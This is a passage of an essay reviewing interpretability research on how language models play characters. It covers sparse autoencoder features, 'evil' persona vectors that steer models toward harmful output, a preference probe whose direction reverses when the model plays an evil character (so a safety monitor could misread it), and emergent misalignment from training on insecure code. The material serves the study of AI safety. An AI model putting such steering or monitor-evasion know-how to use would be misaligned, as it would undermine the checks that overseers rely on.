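*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare three kinds of output from Gemma 3 4B: ordinary replies, replies in character and stories about characters. The four assigned characters were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog.

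All four characters kept part of the assistant. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, including the dog. The characters added their own concepts and tone to this shared core. This fits the view that a model can speak as someone else while the assistant still influences what it says.

In stories, by contrast, the features that bring out the assistant were essentially inactive in the middle and later layers. So we can't assume that the assistant is still the author of a story, checking what each character reveals. But several of the missing features concern habits such as offering help or asking whether the user has questions, which a narrator has little reason to show. Their absence doesn't mean that the model has stopped detecting harm or deciding what to refuse.

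Danilov and colleagues also found two features that were active in most role-play and in stories but rarely in ordinary replies. They call the state these features help produce "Immersive Simulation Mode". Turning the features up made the writing more literary and the characters deeper. Turning them down simplified the characters and made the model seem like an assistant attempting a story, often with an introductory remark first. Measurements of the model's activations confirmed that turning the features down moved it towards the assistant.

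This is the nearest available evidence on the missing test, and it suggests that pulling a model back to the assistant can make its fiction worse. It doesn't show that capping has the same effect, because Danilov and colleagues used deliberately strong changes on a small model, while capping adds only enough to reach the threshold. They also didn't measure refusals, so the result can't show how much safer a model would be if a writer accepted flatter characters.

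Even without an intervention, the default assistant may limit what characters do. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models act out characters from forty books and scripts. The characters stayed recognisable, but the stories moved away from their originals because the models' default behaviour constrained the characters' choices. The same effect could partly explain Yi and colleagues' finding that models play egoists and villains less faithfully. This limit may help prevent harm, but it also makes a model less useful to a writer if a ruthless character keeps making reasonable decisions.

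### Playing a part without adopting its values

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding a persona vector, a direction that tracks a particular trait, for any trait a developer can describe. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the method uses one set of instructions to elicit the trait and another to suppress it. Like the harm and refusal directions, the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Adding a small multiple of the vector for "evil" makes a model's advice slightly less ethical, and adding a large one produces extreme, harmful content. Subtracting the vector weakens the trait.

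A vector for evil lets a developer target malice without pulling every character back towards the assistant. The projection onto that vector just before a model starts its reply also predicts how strongly the trait will appear, so a system could flag a dangerous reply before the model writes it. In fiction, though, this flag would have the same trouble with villains as a harm detector.

Inventiveness and ill will also seem to have different directions. Lambert describes a study by Feng and colleagues that extracted ten vectors, two for each of five standard personality dimensions. Vectors from different dimensions were nearly perpendicular, so the vector for inventiveness was nearly perpendicular to those for compassion and self-interest. This is weak evidence by itself in such a large space. But adding the vectors for inventiveness and outgoingness raised both traits, which at least shows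 that a developer can adjust traits together.

#### Values that change with the character

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence that a role can change more than a model's voice. They gave Gemma 3 27B many pairs of tasks, recorded which task in each pair it chose to complete, and trained a probe to predict those choices from its activations. They then used the probe on 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks, each with an answer already written.

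As the default assistant, the model's preference score was 4.52 points lower for the harmful versions on average. When the prompt made it an evil character, the score was 1.15 points higher for them. A probe based on a separate model that only read the text didn't show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the change.

Gilg and colleagues also pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found. This made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably make the assistant evil. The direction therefore seems to track what the current character favours. A safety monitor trained on the assistant could misread this direction when the model plays a villain.

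This result is evidence that taking on a role can change more than a model's voice. But the prompt told the model to be an evil character, which is different from asking it to write a novel with one in it. A similar experiment could measure the preference score while a model, acting as a novelist, writes a murderer's dialogue. If the score still favoured harmless tasks, the model would be representing the murderer without adopting the murderer's preferences.

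When a model takes on a character, its beliefs seem to change less than its preferences. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, fine-tuned models often withdrew a historical character's false belief while continuing to speak in character. So a model can stay in a role without defending everything the role implies. But the evidence is mixed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a model's internal signal for truth also depended on the character it was playing.

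#### Training a voice and keeping the refusal

Developers can also train a new voice into a model's weights, which Lambert calls character training. He compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic. Asked where to buy steroids, every version declined in its own style. The sarcastic one mocked the user's bodybuilding ambitions and pointed to legal supplements, while the poetic one talked about rivers and patience. The example shows that a model can refuse while keeping a strong voice, though one question can't establish a refusal rate and none of the five characters was a villain.

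When a model is trained to play villains, the context of the training examples may matter more than the villains' lines. Marks and colleagues argue that training on a reply makes the assistant more like whoever would have given that reply in that situation. They give the example of a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play and learns to act, whereas praise for actual bullying would teach the child to bully.

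Experiments on computer code support this. Training a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can cause emergent misalignment. Training on the same code with prompts that explicitly request it doesn't have that broad effect, because complying with such a request is weak evidence about the writer's character.

A developer could apply the same idea to fiction by making clear in each training example that the user wants a villain's part in a story. The model might then learn to write villains without becoming more like them. The examples still couldn't safely include working instructions for a crime, since the model would learn to supply them whenever a user asked for a story. A developer could instead add the persona vector for evil during training, so that the model can fit the villain's lines without changing its weights in that direction. Neither method would help writers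 much if it also made the villains less convincing.
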